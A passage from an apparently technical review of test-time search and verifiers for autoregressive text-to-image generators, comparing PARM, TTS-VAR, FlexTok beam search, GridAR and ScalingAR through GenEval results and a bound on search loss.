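| Chance that one continuation passes | Chance that the label is "yes" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 16% | 50% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.99% |

The rule thus records whether success is still possible, but gives little information about how likely it is. A partial image whose completions fail five times out of six still gets a "yes" about half the time. The labels are useful for finding hopeless candidates, because the chance of a "yes" rises steeply as the chance of success increases from zero. They are much less useful for choosing between a fair candidate and an excellent one, because raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% adds only six percentage points to the chance of a "yes".

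The label also depends on the prompt. After the first round, Show-o has fixed very little of the image, so a continuation succeeds about as often as a fresh image would. On GenEval, fresh images pass 95% of the time for single objects and 11% for position. If every prompt in a category had the average pass rate, nearly all the earliest images of single objects would be labelled "yes", but only 37% of those testing position would be. *Athena* (2025) makes the same point about mathematics, where hard labels vary with the number of continuations, the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model that completes it. A network can predict such labels fairly well from the prompt alone, but this doesn't help a search, because all its candidates share one prompt.

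In mathematics, good evidence supports the "any" rule. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the rule matched their labels 86% of the time with four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, because faulty steps had more chances to reach a right answer by luck. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations and found that each increase in the number of successes required made the trained model worse.

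This probably doesn't carry over to images. A line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it, so when a continuation of a correct line fails, the error is in a later line, and counting the failure against the correct one adds noise. A half-generated image isn't right or wrong in this way. A search needs the probability that the image will end well, which the soft label estimates directly. Guo and colleagues report no test of soft labels. They also ask the process model a question that doesn't match their labels, which is whether the intermediate image "accurately represents" the prompt, while the label records whether a continuation could.

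### Outcome model against process model

Guo and colleagues tested each verifier on Show-o with 20 candidates. The table gives GenEval scores by skill, including those for PARM.

| Verifier | Overall | Position | Colour of each object | Counting | Two objects | Colours | Single object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Outcome model, no fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
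| Outcome model, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Process model, no fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Process model, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| PARM | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Without fine-tuning, the process model did no better overall than accepting the first image. Fine-tuning raised its overall score by 0.02. With one test image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, a score near 0.5 would vary by about that much by chance.

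The usual result in mathematics is the opposite, with process models outperforming outcome models. Wang and colleagues had verifiers choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter language model, and their process model reached 44.5% on a set of competition problems, against 40.4% for an outcome model.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Early images are blurry because Show-o has decoded only a few regions, and LLaVA-OneVision can't judge them because it was trained on ordinary, finished pictures. Late images are too similar for the verifier to distinguish usefully. They support both points with example pictures, such as a refrigerator and a carrot in front of a television, but don't measure the verifier's accuracy at each round.

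The first explanation is plausible, and fine-tuning evidently didn't overcome the problem. The second depends at least as much on the search as on the images. The outcome model chooses among 20 independent pictures, but the process model selects greedily, so by the late rounds all its candidates descend from a single partial image and look alike. Their shared layout comes from early choices, which the verifier made when the partial images showed almost nothing.

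The experiment therefore compares two search procedures as well as two verifiers. With the same training, a process model might have done better if it had been used to score 20 independent images halfway through, with only the best few completed. Greedy selection can produce good results, as Riise and colleagues showed on Infinity, where the verifier scored a completed version of every candidate.

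### The three tasks of PARM

PARM changes the search, the labels and the timing together. It is one fine-tuned copy of LLaVA-OneVision that answers three questions.

1. *Is the image clear enough to judge?* The program asks this about each candidate after each round. If the answer is "no", generation simply continues.
2. *Can this image still become a good one?* The program asks this once a candidate is clear. A "no" ends that candidate, and a "yes" lets it run to completion.
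3. *Does the finished image represent the prompt?* Among the survivors, the program keeps the image with the highest probability of "yes", just as the outcome model does. If there are no survivors, it falls back on the candidate with the lowest probability of "no".

The second question relies on an observation about Show-o: once a picture is clear, its layout rarely changes much.

Guo and colleagues trained PARM on 400,000 examples built from the same 13,000 prompts, with 120,000 for clarity, 80,000 for potential and 200,000 for the final choice. They set the clarity labels by round number, without judging each picture's clarity. Show-o usually produces its first clear picture between rounds 8 and 12, so they labelled images from after round 11 "yes" and images from before round 10 "no". They report that the trained model still adapts to the picture, and that its first "yes" can come anywhere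 between rounds 8 and 12.

The labels for potential come from images after round 11. Each partial image takes the label of the finished image it became, instead of a label from the "any of four" rule. This label is "yes" with probability p, so a model trained on many such labels with the usual loss learns to estimate p and can distinguish a 50% candidate from a 90% one. This method needs no extra continuations, but the labels are noisy because each depends on a single ending. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the same trade-off for mathematics, where labels taken from a solution's own outcome use data more efficiently but give less accurate estimates than repeated continuations.

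### One prompt with twenty candidates

This example uses the prompt "a clock to the left of a bowl" and invented counts, but it follows the procedure Guo and colleagues describe.

Show-o starts 20 images from different random draws. For the first eight rounds, PARM classifies none as clear. After round 9, six are clear. Four of these show the clock on the wrong side or no bowl, so PARM rejects them and the other two continue. After round 10, ten more are clear, and PARM rejects six. The last four become clear after round 12, and PARM rejects two. Eight candidates reach round 18, and PARM picks the one with the highest probability of "yes".

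Show-o runs 264 rounds in this example, against 360 for twenty complete images, a saving of 27%. But the verifier must produce 230 answers (202 to the clarity question, 20 to the potential question and eight to the final question), while the outcome model produces only 20. At the 500 milliseconds per answer that Riise and colleagues measured for LLaVA-OneVision, that takes 115 seconds instead of 10. Starting the clarity checks at round 8 would reduce it to 45 seconds. Guo and colleagues compare methods using equal numbers of candidates, not equal computation, so PARM's higher score is not evidence that it is more efficient.

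PARM combines a strength from each of the older designs. Like a process model, it can judge a partly generated image and stop work on one that has already gone wrong. Like an outcome model, it chooses among finished images that were generated independently, so an early mistake by the verifier removes one candidate without affecting the others.

### Where does PARM's lead come from?

PARM never branches and only removes candidates from the original 20. Given the same random draws, its final choice is therefore always an image that the outcome model could also have selected. PARM can beat best-of-20 only by selecting better from the same images.

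If Show-o got every position prompt right 11% of the time, at least one of 20 images would be correct for 90% of the prompts. The real figure must be lower, because some prompts are harder than others. Even so, the fine-tuned outcome model scored only 0.25 on position and PARM only 0.29, so both must often have selected a wrong image when a correct one was available.

PARM scores 0.67, four points above the fine-tuned outcome model's 0.63. Guo and colleagues write "+6%", which matches the ratio of the two scores. Nearly half of the lead comes from assigning the right colour to each of two objects, where PARM scores 0.45 and the outcome model 0.33. Fine-tuning had lowered the outcome model's score on this task from 0.39.

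Two mechanisms could explain the lead. The check for potential may remove images that would wrongly pass the final question. Or training on three tasks may have made PARM better at judging finished images, in which case the checks during generation contribute little. Running PARM's final question alone on all 20 images would distinguish between these explanations, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

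In mathematics, a verifier can help select good final answers while being poor at judging the steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared process models trained on continuation labels with ones trained on human labels. Choosing the best of eight solutions gave slightly better results with continuation labels, 65.9% correct against 64.9%. But on a test of finding the first faulty step, the model trained on continuation labels scored 40.1, against 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. Similarly, PARM's GenEval score is evidence of good selection, but only indirect evidence that it can judge an unfinished image.

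### Adding preference training

A generator can also learn from the labels directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of images for the same prompt, one labelled "yes" and the other "no", and trains the generator to make the first more probable relative to the second. Guo and colleagues trained Show-o on 10,000 such pairs, then generated fresh images with the new version and trained it again on 7,000 pairs. Without any search, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.62 after the first round and 0.65 after the second.

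Search still helped after the generator was retrained. Selecting from 20 of its images scored 0.74 with PARM and 0.72 with the fine-tuned outcome model. When PARM also scored images during the preference training, the result was 0.77, the best in the study, compared with 0.75 when the outcome model filled both roles. PARM's lead was 0.02 in both comparisons, about half its lead on the original generator.

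*Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026) compares 0.77 with the 0.83 it reports for a method in which the generator makes an average of 2.62 intermediate pictures. It criticises PARM for relying on intermediate states that are often fuzzy and hard for a person to interpret, and trains on readable pictures instead. The 0.06 difference cannot be attributed to readable pictures alone, because the method also uses a different generator, BAGEL. The comparison of sampling steps, 131 against 1,000, is also unfavourable to PARM. The 1,000 figure implies 50 steps for each of 20 candidates, but Show-o used 18 rounds per candidate in Guo and colleagues' experiments, or at most 360 in total.

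### PARM on row-by-row generators

Guo and colleagues also applied the verifiers to LlamaGen and Janus-Pro, which produce the grid of tokens row by row. They did not retrain the verifiers, which had learned only from Show-o's images.

| Generator | No search | Outcome model, no fine-tuning | Outcome model, fine-tuned | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| LlamaGen | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
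| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

LlamaGen's six skill scores with PARM average 0.45, so the published 0.46 appears slightly high. On Janus-Pro, PARM's lead over the fine-tuned outcome model comes almost entirely from matching colours to objects, where it scores 0.85 against 0.76. PARM scores slightly lower on counting, at 0.80 against 0.82.

It is easy to see why the final question transfers, since finished images from different generators look much alike. It is harder to see why the other two do, because a half-finished Show-o image is vague in places all over the canvas, while a half-finished Janus-Pro image has a sharp upper half and no lower half. PARM learned to label an image clear when it looked like the output of Show-o's later rounds, and Guo and colleagues describe no adjustment for images that are sharp but incomplete. If the clarity check passed images only near the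 end of generation, PARM would be acting as an outcome model with an extra question.

*Progress by Pieces* (2025) adapts the checks to this kind of generator. The generator first makes four versions of the top quarter of an image, and a verifier examines the four strips together. The generator then extends the approved strips into four half-images, which the verifier also checks, and finally into four complete images, from which an outcome model chooses. Excluding verification, the method generates as many tokens as best-of-4. The verifier judges only parts that are already final, so blur is not a problem, but a good top quarter is no evidence about an object that belongs at the bottom.

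### Correcting a finished image

PARM++ adds a fourth task after the final choice, in which the verifier checks the selected image against the prompt once more. If it finds a mismatch, it generates a description of the error. The generator then makes a new version from the prompt, the image and this description. This repeats until the verifier finds no mismatch or the generator has made three corrections. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes a zebra below a piece of broccoli, but the image shows the zebra standing on top, and the verifier describes this error.

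Both the verifier and the image generator, Show-o, need extra training before Show-o can revise images using the verifier's written criticism. Guo and colleagues trained the verifier on a further 120,000 examples. About 80% of these were faulty images, each with a description by GPT-4o of how the image differed from the prompt. Show-o had never learned to revise an image this way, so they trained it on 10,000 groups, each containing a prompt, a bad image, a good image and a criticism of the bad one.

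The retraining slightly lowered Show-o's score without search, from 0.53 to 0.51. On the retrained generator, the fine-tuned outcome model reached 0.58 and PARM reached 0.64. PARM++ reached 0.61 without correction and 0.70 with it. Correction therefore adds 0.09 for the same verifier, and the score of 0.70 is 0.03 above PARM's on the original Show-o. Unlike selection, correction can produce an image that was not among the first 20. It also uses up to three more rounds of generation, and Guo and colleagues do not compare it with using the same computation to generate more candidates. Correction does not require judging unfinished images, because PARM++ evaluates only complete ones at this step.

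### How much of the gain is fit to GenEval?

Every score in the study comes from GenEval, and so does most of the training data. The prompts follow GenEval's six templates, and its metric supplied the labels for the outcome model. PARM's labels for potential and for the final choice come from the same set, as do the first pairs for preference training. Removing the test prompts prevents the verifier from memorising them, but it still learns to predict the metric used to evaluate it, so GenEval is hardly a held-out measure. If the detector classifies a malformed bench as a bench, the verifier learns to accept it too, and the final score goes up.

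The outcome model without fine-tuning learned nothing from these labels, so comparing PARM with it limits how much of PARM's gain could come from fit to the benchmark. The outcome model raised Show-o from 0.53 to 0.61, a gain of 0.08. PARM's gain on Show-o is 0.14, so fit to the benchmark can account for roughly 0.06 of it at most. The limit is higher for the other generators, at 0.07 of 0.11 on Janus-Pro and 0.11 of 0.14 on LlamaGen. Some of this extra gain is surely real improvement, since a model trained to count objects should count better in any picture. Human ratings or a second benchmark could separate real improvement from fit to the benchmark, but the study has neither.

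Comparisons with other systems are less reliable. Guo and colleagues compare their best result, 0.77, with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion model that they tested without search or training on GenEval's labels, so the 15-point gap is weak evidence of which system makes better pictures.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark with a fixed automatic judge becomes less accurate as generators improve, and they find that this is a significant problem for GenEval. The concern is greatest for strong generators such as Janus-Pro, where a few points separate the verifiers and the judge's errors may be about as large as those differences.

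## How does the order of generation affect when an image can be scored?

PARM judges an image from Show-o only once it is clear, usually between rounds 8 and 12 of 18. How long a verifier must wait depends on the order in which the generator produces tokens, because that order determines what the decoder can show partway through. Next-scale generation gives a blurred version of the whole picture, while row-by-row generation gives a sharp top with nothing below it. Ordered tokens give a complete-looking picture whose details may still change.

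### When early scores begin to predict final ones

Zhekai Chen and colleagues, who built the resampling method TTS-VAR for Infinity, measured when an early score becomes a good guide to the final one. They generate several candidates for a prompt and score all of them with ImageReward at every scale. The consistency of a scale is the share of cases in which the candidate that leads at that scale also leads at the end:

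$$C_k = \Pr\Big[\arg\max_i\, r(x_k^{(i)}, c) = \arg\max_i\, r(x_K^{(i)}, c)\Big]$$

Here x_k^{(i)} is the picture decoded from candidate i after scale k, and K is the last scale. Random guessing would give a consistency of 0.5 with two candidates and 0.25 with four. Consistency is low at the coarse scales and becomes fairly high from about scale 6 (K = 12). This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that early images are too blurry to judge. The measure compares ImageReward only with itself, so high consistency means that an early score predicts the final score, not that either score is accurate.

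Chen and colleagues also tested the effect on the search by adding a resampling step at a single scale to best-of-2 and best-of-4. Resampling at scale 3 clearly lowered the final ImageReward score, while resampling at later scales raised it somewhat. Resampling replaces some candidates with copies of others, which leaves less variety for the final choice. Even a completely uninformative score would therefore cause some loss, so the loss at scale 3 doesn't prove that early scores are misleading.

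Selecting more often after scale 6 did not improve GenEval. With four candidates, the score was 0.728 when the program resampled at scales 6 and 9 and 0.721 when it resampled at every scale from 6 to 11, compared with 0.724 for best-of-4. Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of using a candidate's history. Selecting by a candidate's highest score so far worked about as well as selecting by its current score. Selecting by its improvement since the previous scale worked badly, giving 0.703, probably because a candidate can improve a lot just because it scored poorly one scale earlier.

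The coarse scales, where scores are least reliable, also affect the picture most. *StepVAR* (2026), a study of how to speed up generation, provides evidence from HART, another next-scale generator. The experiment skipped 70% of the tokens at two neighbouring scales at a time and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. FID rose sharply when the skipped tokens were from early, coarse scales and hardly changed when they were from late ones. A search that delays scoring until scores are reliable therefore chooses among pictures whose layout is already fixed.

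### Keeping different layouts until scores are usable

TTS-VAR deals with this by selecting for variety first and for reward later. The early selection uses DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, to describe each patch of a picture by a vector of features. Chen and colleagues reduce each vector to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the features vary most. The numbers form a coarse map of each candidate's layout. A clustering algorithm groups similar maps, and the program keeps the candidate closest to the centre of each group.

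With N = 8, the search starts with 64 candidates. Clustering at scale 2 reduces them to 48 and clustering at scale 5 to 32. Resampling by ImageReward then leaves 16 after scale 6 and eight after scale 9.

Dropping early candidates at random would leave N ordinary samples, so best-of-N is a fair baseline for clustering alone. With N = 4, clustering raised GenEval from 0.724 to 0.729 in one test and 0.734 in another. Adding the resampling steps raised the score to 0.744. Variety alone therefore contributes little, and most of the gain appears once ImageReward is used to select among the varied candidates.

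The table gives the GenEval results by skill for N = 8.

| Method | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour of each object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity, no search | 0.695 | 0.835 | 0.592 | 0.929 | 0.202 | 0.615 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.736 | 0.920 | 0.676 | 0.944 | 0.215 | 0.670 |
| TTS-VAR, N = 8 | 0.753 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.932 | 0.217 | 0.680 |

The largest improvement over best-of-8 is in counting. Chen and colleagues explain that a layout with room for four objects instead of three is hard to correct at later scales, so having other layouts available helps. Position depends just as much on layout but hardly improves, probably because ImageReward scores position too poorly to identify the right layout even when the pool contains one.

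The method also helps when only one image is completed. Starting with eight candidates and finishing one scored 0.725, about the same as completing four independent images and keeping the best. On T2I-CompBench, the average score rose from 0.569 without search to 0.612 with best-of-8 and 0.623 with TTS-VAR.

*ATLAS* (2026) uses the reward model even later. Its early selection relies on the generator's attention, which is how strongly each part of the image draws on each word of the prompt. It uses ImageReward for only one selection, after scale 8 on Infinity and scale 9 on Switti, another next-scale generator. Only the chosen candidate runs through the remaining scales.

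The alternative to waiting is to adapt the scorer to early images. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) does this for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and also produce noisy early images. It trains a scorer to predict, from each intermediate image, the score that an ordinary reward model gives the finished image from the same run, minimising the squared error. A scorer trained this way learns the average final score for similar intermediate images, which is close to what a search needs. However, it can't recover information that the early image lacks, and the paper acknowledges that predicting the final score from a very noisy image is inherently difficult.

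### Ordered tokens against a grid

The comparisons so far involve different generators, so the effect of order is hard to isolate. Zhitong Gao and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, training data and training compute. One generates FlexTok's ordered tokens, and the other generates a grid of tokens row by row. They used CLIPScore, here multiplied by 100, as the verifier and took 300 prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

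Without search, the models scored nearly the same, at 80.4 for ordered tokens and 79.1 for the grid. Beam search with five partial images, ten candidates for each and 32 checks raised the ordered model by 13.05 points to 93.4 and the grid model by 2.53 points to 81.6. With 1,000 captions, the gains were 13.44 and 2.40 points. For a sequence of 256 tokens, this search takes 2,880 function evaluations, about as many as best-of-11.

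Best-of-N and lookahead search improved the two models by similar amounts. In both methods the verifier scores finished or nearly finished images, so the difference under beam search must come mainly from the partial images it scores along the way. The first token of a grid describes a patch in the top left corner, while FlexTok's first token already narrows down the subject. When the team decoded single first tokens nine times each, with different random draws, the nine pictures usually showed one kind of thing, such as plants, bags or furniture.

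Token order only partly explains this. CLIP was not trained to score the padded images that an unfinished grid produces, whereas FlexTok's decoder always produces something close to a normal image. Infinity's early scales also cover the whole canvas, but they decode to a blur. Early scoring seems to need both tokens that determine the content the prompt asks for and a decoder that can turn them into an image the verifier can interpret.

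The gains above were measured with the same score that the search maximised. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on GenEval with ImageReward as the verifier, beam search again raised the verifier's score much more for the ordered model, but GenEval accuracy improved more modestly. They attribute this to the mismatch between a continuous score and a pass-or-fail test.

Another experiment had FlexTok and Janus draw the subject of a reference picture in a new scene, although neither model had learned to use reference pictures. The verifier was DreamSim, which scores how similar two images look to people. On DINO-I, a separate measure of similarity to the reference, beam search raised FlexTok's score from 32.5 to 50.9. Janus's score rose only from 34.8 to 40.7, even with lookahead to the end of the image at every check. FlexTok's score for following the text prompt fell slightly,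 from 34.1 to 33.1.

### Do other generators show the same pattern?

Gao and colleagues also ran beam search with nine checks on three published models, again with CLIPScore as the verifier. For Infinity, they started at the fifth scale because the first four were too coarse to guide the search.

| Model | Order | No search | Beam search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | row by row | 82.3 | 87.6 | 5.3 |
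| Infinity | coarse to fine scales | 81.9 | 88.1 | 6.2 |
| FlexTok | ordered tokens | 80.4 | 90.0 | 9.6 |

They conclude that any coarse-to-fine order helps and that ordering by meaning helps most. The results fit that ranking, but the gap between Janus and Infinity is under one point. The controlled comparison is much better evidence, because these models differ in much besides order. Janus, for example, gained twice as much with nine checks as the controlled grid model did with 32, although both generate row by row.

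Lookahead, which completes every candidate before scoring it, provides a check on the explanation. With lookahead, Janus and FlexTok both reached 92.3, so FlexTok's advantage disappears when the verifier scores finished images. This takes much more compute for Janus. A Janus image has 576 tokens, and with nine evenly spaced checks the search takes about 118,500 evaluations, compared with 3,330 for plain beam search.

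Like FlexTok, Semanticist is a tokenizer with ordered tokens, trained with a form of nested dropout. Its generator has the same architecture as LlamaGen-L, so the two are fairly closely matched. Both generate an image from one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and CLIPScore compares the image with either a short phrase containing the name or a detailed caption.

| Model | Text for the verifier | No search | Best-of-10 | Beam search | Lookahead |
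|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semanticist | class name | 74.6 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| LlamaGen-L | class name | 76.9 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Semanticist | detailed caption | 70.7 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| LlamaGen-L | detailed caption | 73.5 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 79.4 |

Beam search beats best-of-10 on Semanticist but loses to it on LlamaGen-L. Compute explains part of this difference. Semanticist uses only 32 tokens per image, so beam search takes 360 evaluations and best-of-10 takes 330. LlamaGen-L uses 256 tokens, and beam search with its four checks takes 1,480 evaluations while best-of-10 takes 2,570. But even lookahead, which takes far more evaluations, doesn't beat best-of-10 on LlamaGen-L.

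### Making images by search alone

If early tokens carry enough meaning, a search might not need a generator to propose them. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the text-conditioned FlexTok model with weaker sources of candidates. In the most extreme version, the search drew a random 10% of the 64,000 possible tokens at each step, decoded the resulting sequences and kept those the verifier scored highest. They used 180 GenEval prompts for images of one or two objects.

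| Source of candidate tokens | Search | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | yes | 79% | 32% |
| Generator without the prompt | yes | 85% | 33% |
| Generator with the prompt | yes | 100% | 81% |
| Generator with the prompt | no | 97% | 48% |

Random tokens produce the right object about four times in five when only the verifier links them to the prompt. This doesn't work with grid tokens or unordered one-dimensional tokens, because the early choices reveal too little about the later ones.

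The procedure still depends on a good deal of training, because FlexTok's decoder is a generative model that supplies much of the picture. With two objects, the search reaches only 32%, well below what the normal generator achieves without search. It also sometimes leaves out an object, such as the wine in one prompt. A good source of candidates therefore remains important even when every intermediate picture is easy to judge.

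### How much can a search lose by judging too early?

Gao and colleagues support their experiments with a bound on the search's loss. Let g be the verifier's score for a given prompt, x* the possible image with the highest score, and x̂ the image that the search returns. The search gap is

$$\Delta = g(x^*) - g(\hat{x})$$

If x̂ isn't x*, then at some step t the search dropped the partial sequence leading to x*. Let x*₁:ₜ be the picture decoded from that sequence, and x̂₁:ₜ the picture decoded from the partial sequence that led to x̂. Since the search kept the sequence leading to x̂ and dropped the one leading to x*, g(x̂₁:ₜ) ≥ g(x*₁:ₜ).

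Now let F be the highest score that any completion of a partial sequence can reach. An ideal verifier would score every partial image with F. Let B be the largest possible difference between F and the score the partial image actually gets. Then

$$g(x^*) = F(x^*_{1:t}) \le g(x^*_{1:t}) + B \le g(\hat{x}_{1:t}) + B \le F(\hat{x}_{1:t}) + 2B$$

The equality holds because x* is the best completion of its own beginning. The first and last inequalities follow from the definition of B, and the middle one follows from which sequence the search kept. B appears twice because the score can be too low for the dropped sequence and too high for the one kept.

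The search may also fail to find the best completion of the sequence it kept. If η is this later loss, then F(x̂₁:ₜ) = g(x̂) + η, and substituting gives Δ ≤ 2B + η.

The last step connects B to the pictures. It assumes that g is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the image can only change the score by a limited amount:

$$|g(a) - g(b)| \le L\,\lVert a - b \rVert$$

for any two images a and b, where L is a constant and the distance is measured between pixels. Let ε be the largest distance between a partial decode and any finished image that could follow from it. Every completion's score is then within Lε of the partial image's score. This includes the best completion, so B ≤ Lε and

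$$\Delta \le 2L\varepsilon + \eta$$

For example, if L = 0.01, ε = 5 and η = 0.02, the search ends at most 0.12 below the highest possible score. Halving ε would reduce this limit to 0.07.

FlexTok is trained with nested dropout, which should make ε shrink quickly. A grid tokenizer is trained only on complete grids, so halfway through generation the lower half of the image can still turn out in many ways and ε stays large.

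The bound explains the pattern better than it predicts the size of the effect, because Gao and colleagues don't estimate L or ε, and both could be large. Small changes to pixels can greatly alter a neural network's output, which would make L very large. ε is the worst case over all completions, while nested dropout reduces the average error. Even if a FlexTok token always decodes to a plant, those plants can differ in most of their pixels. A looser upper limit for grid tokens also doesn't prove that search does worse on them, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

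Every term in the bound concerns the verifier's score, so the bound does not cover true quality. If CLIPScore gives its highest score to a distorted picture, a small search gap means that the search finds an image that scores nearly as high as that picture. Tokens that are easier to search make both good images and the verifier's mistakes easier to find.

### Judging strips of a row-by-row image

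Most generators in use still produce grids row by row, but their images can be scored early without changing the tokens. GridAR, the method in *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, CVPR 2026), checks four candidates after a quarter of the image has been generated and again after half.

This method differs from beam search mainly in checking whether each strip can still lead to an image that satisfies the prompt, instead of ranking the strips. Ranking would penalise a candidate just because its objects belong further down. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, receives the strips and is told that the rest of each image is missing. It labels each strip "possible" or "impossible", and its instructions allow "impossible" only if the image certainly can't satisfy the prompt any more. For example, if a prompt asks for four bags and five handles are already visible,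 the strip is "impossible". The program replaces each rejected strip with a copy of an accepted one and keeps everything else.

Park and colleagues tested the verifiers on 720 partial images that people had labelled, using F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4.1 scored 90 on quarter images and 88 on half images, while the open model MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 72 and 76. Weaker models sometimes reject strips that show only background. On Janus-Pro, the verifier rejected 2.5% of the quarter images and 21% of the half images, so a quarter of a picture rarely contains enough evidence to rule it out. Adding a check after one eighth of the image raised the average benchmark score only from 0.569 to 0.571.

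GridAR's other component uses the half-finished image to rewrite the prompt. Row-by-row models generate without a layout for the whole canvas and may draw too few objects in the remaining part. If the prompt specifies eight bears and three are visible, the new prompt specifies three on the top and five on the bottom. The generator already uses classifier-free guidance, which compares its token predictions with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. GridAR adds a second guidance term towards the rewritten prompt, after removing the part that overlaps with the original term. Switching to the new prompt instead works almost as well, with an average score of 0.562 compared with 0.565.

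On T2I-CompBench++, Janus-Pro averaged 0.476 with best-of-4, 0.494 with best-of-8 and 0.565 with GridAR at N = 4. GridAR took 36.5 seconds per batch, and best-of-8 took 49.1. Since doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.018, replacing about a fifth of them halfway through is unlikely to explain GridAR's gain of 0.089 over best-of-4. Most of that gain probably comes from rewriting the prompt, which changes what the generator draws, rather than from scoring unfinished images.

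The advantage is smaller elsewhere. On LlamaGen, GridAR scored 0.415 with N = 4, slightly below best-of-8's 0.423, and 0.443 with N = 8. On GenEval, GridAR with N = 8 scored 0.88 against best-of-8's 0.86 on Janus-Pro, and 0.46 against 0.44 on LlamaGen. The difference was clearer in a human evaluation, where twenty participants compared images for 50 prompts from T2I-CompBench++. They chose GridAR's image as the best match 83% of the time, best-of-8's 12.5% and a single unselected image 4%.

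### Using the generator's own confidence

*ScalingAR* (Harold Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prunes candidates according to the generator's confidence in its own tokens, without decoding partial images or using a reward model.

The main signal is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability of codebook entry v at position t. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and equal probabilities give 0.69. Low entropy means that the generator strongly favours a few tokens. The program combines this with the gap between the two most probable tokens and smooths the result over time. It also tracks the most uncertain 10% of the blocks in the grid, so that a malformed face can count against an otherwise confident picture.

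A generator's predictions can have high confidence even when the prompt barely affects them. To detect this, the program measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the prompt. A value near zero means the prompt has almost no influence.

Pruning begins after the first 12.5% of the tokens. The program flags candidates whose confidence falls below a moving threshold, set at roughly the 20th percentile of the current group, and drops them unless their confidence recovers within 32 tokens. It returns the finished candidate with the highest confidence. It also adjusts the strength of classifier-free guidance during generation, increasing it when the prompt's influence weakens.

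With eight candidates, the method raised GenEval from 0.32 to 0.36 on LlamaGen and from 0.73 to 0.77 on the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. It generated an average of 2,350 tokens per LlamaGen image, compared with 8,192 for best-of-8, and took 70 seconds instead of 218. On TIIF-Bench, which tests how well images follow detailed instructions, LlamaGen rose from 40.4 to 46.5. Pruning alone reached 45.1. Adjusting the guidance alone reached 43.8, more than half of the full gain, without selecting among candidates.

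Harold Chen and colleagues' comparison with best-of-N on LlamaGen is hard to accept. They report that best-of-8 with ImageReward lowered GenEval from 0.32 to 0.15. Picking one of the eight images at random would have left the score near 0.32, so ImageReward would have had to score the wrong images higher systematically. Park and colleagues, using a vision-language model as the scorer, found that best-of-8 raised LlamaGen from 0.34 to 0.44. Harold Chen and colleagues' results on AR-GRPO, a row-by-row model trained with reinforcement learning, are more believable. Best-of-8 raised the score from 0.31 to 0.44, and their method reached 0.49, an advantage of 0.05 over best-of-8.

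Confidence is also a limited guide to correctness. A generator can assign high probability to a plain wall where the prompt asks for a clock, and Harold Chen and colleagues themselves note that high entropy doesn't guarantee a bad image. When Zhitong Gao and colleagues used the generator's own token probabilities as the verifier on FlexTok, the GenEval score rose from 57% to only 60%, compared with 67% using ImageReward. Confidence takes almost no extra compute to measure and is available from the first token, so it is better suited to discarding candidates that are going wrong than to choosing the best of those that remain.

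## How are several reward models combined into one scorer?

Most common reward models have a weakness that another one lacks. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, CLIPScore doesn't measure beauty, and ImageReward is poor at assessing position. Developers can combine such models in three ways. They can run all of them on every image and combine the scores. They can average the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of several networks to get one network that produces a single score. Or they can train one network on several tasks or datasets, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained PARM to assess both unfinished and finished images.

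Combining scores works with any set of models but takes longer because every model has to run. Averaging weights adds no running time but works only for closely related networks.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose M scorers give an image x the scores r₁(x), …, r_M(x) for one prompt. Five common rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{weighted sum:} \quad & \sum_m w_m\, r_m(x) \\
\text{normalised average:} \quad & \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{r_m(x)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m} \\
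\text{rank average:} \quad & \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{rank}_m(x) \\
\text{minimum:} \quad & \min_m r_m(x) \\
\text{penalised mean:} \quad & \bar r(x) - \beta\, s(x)
\end{aligned}
$$

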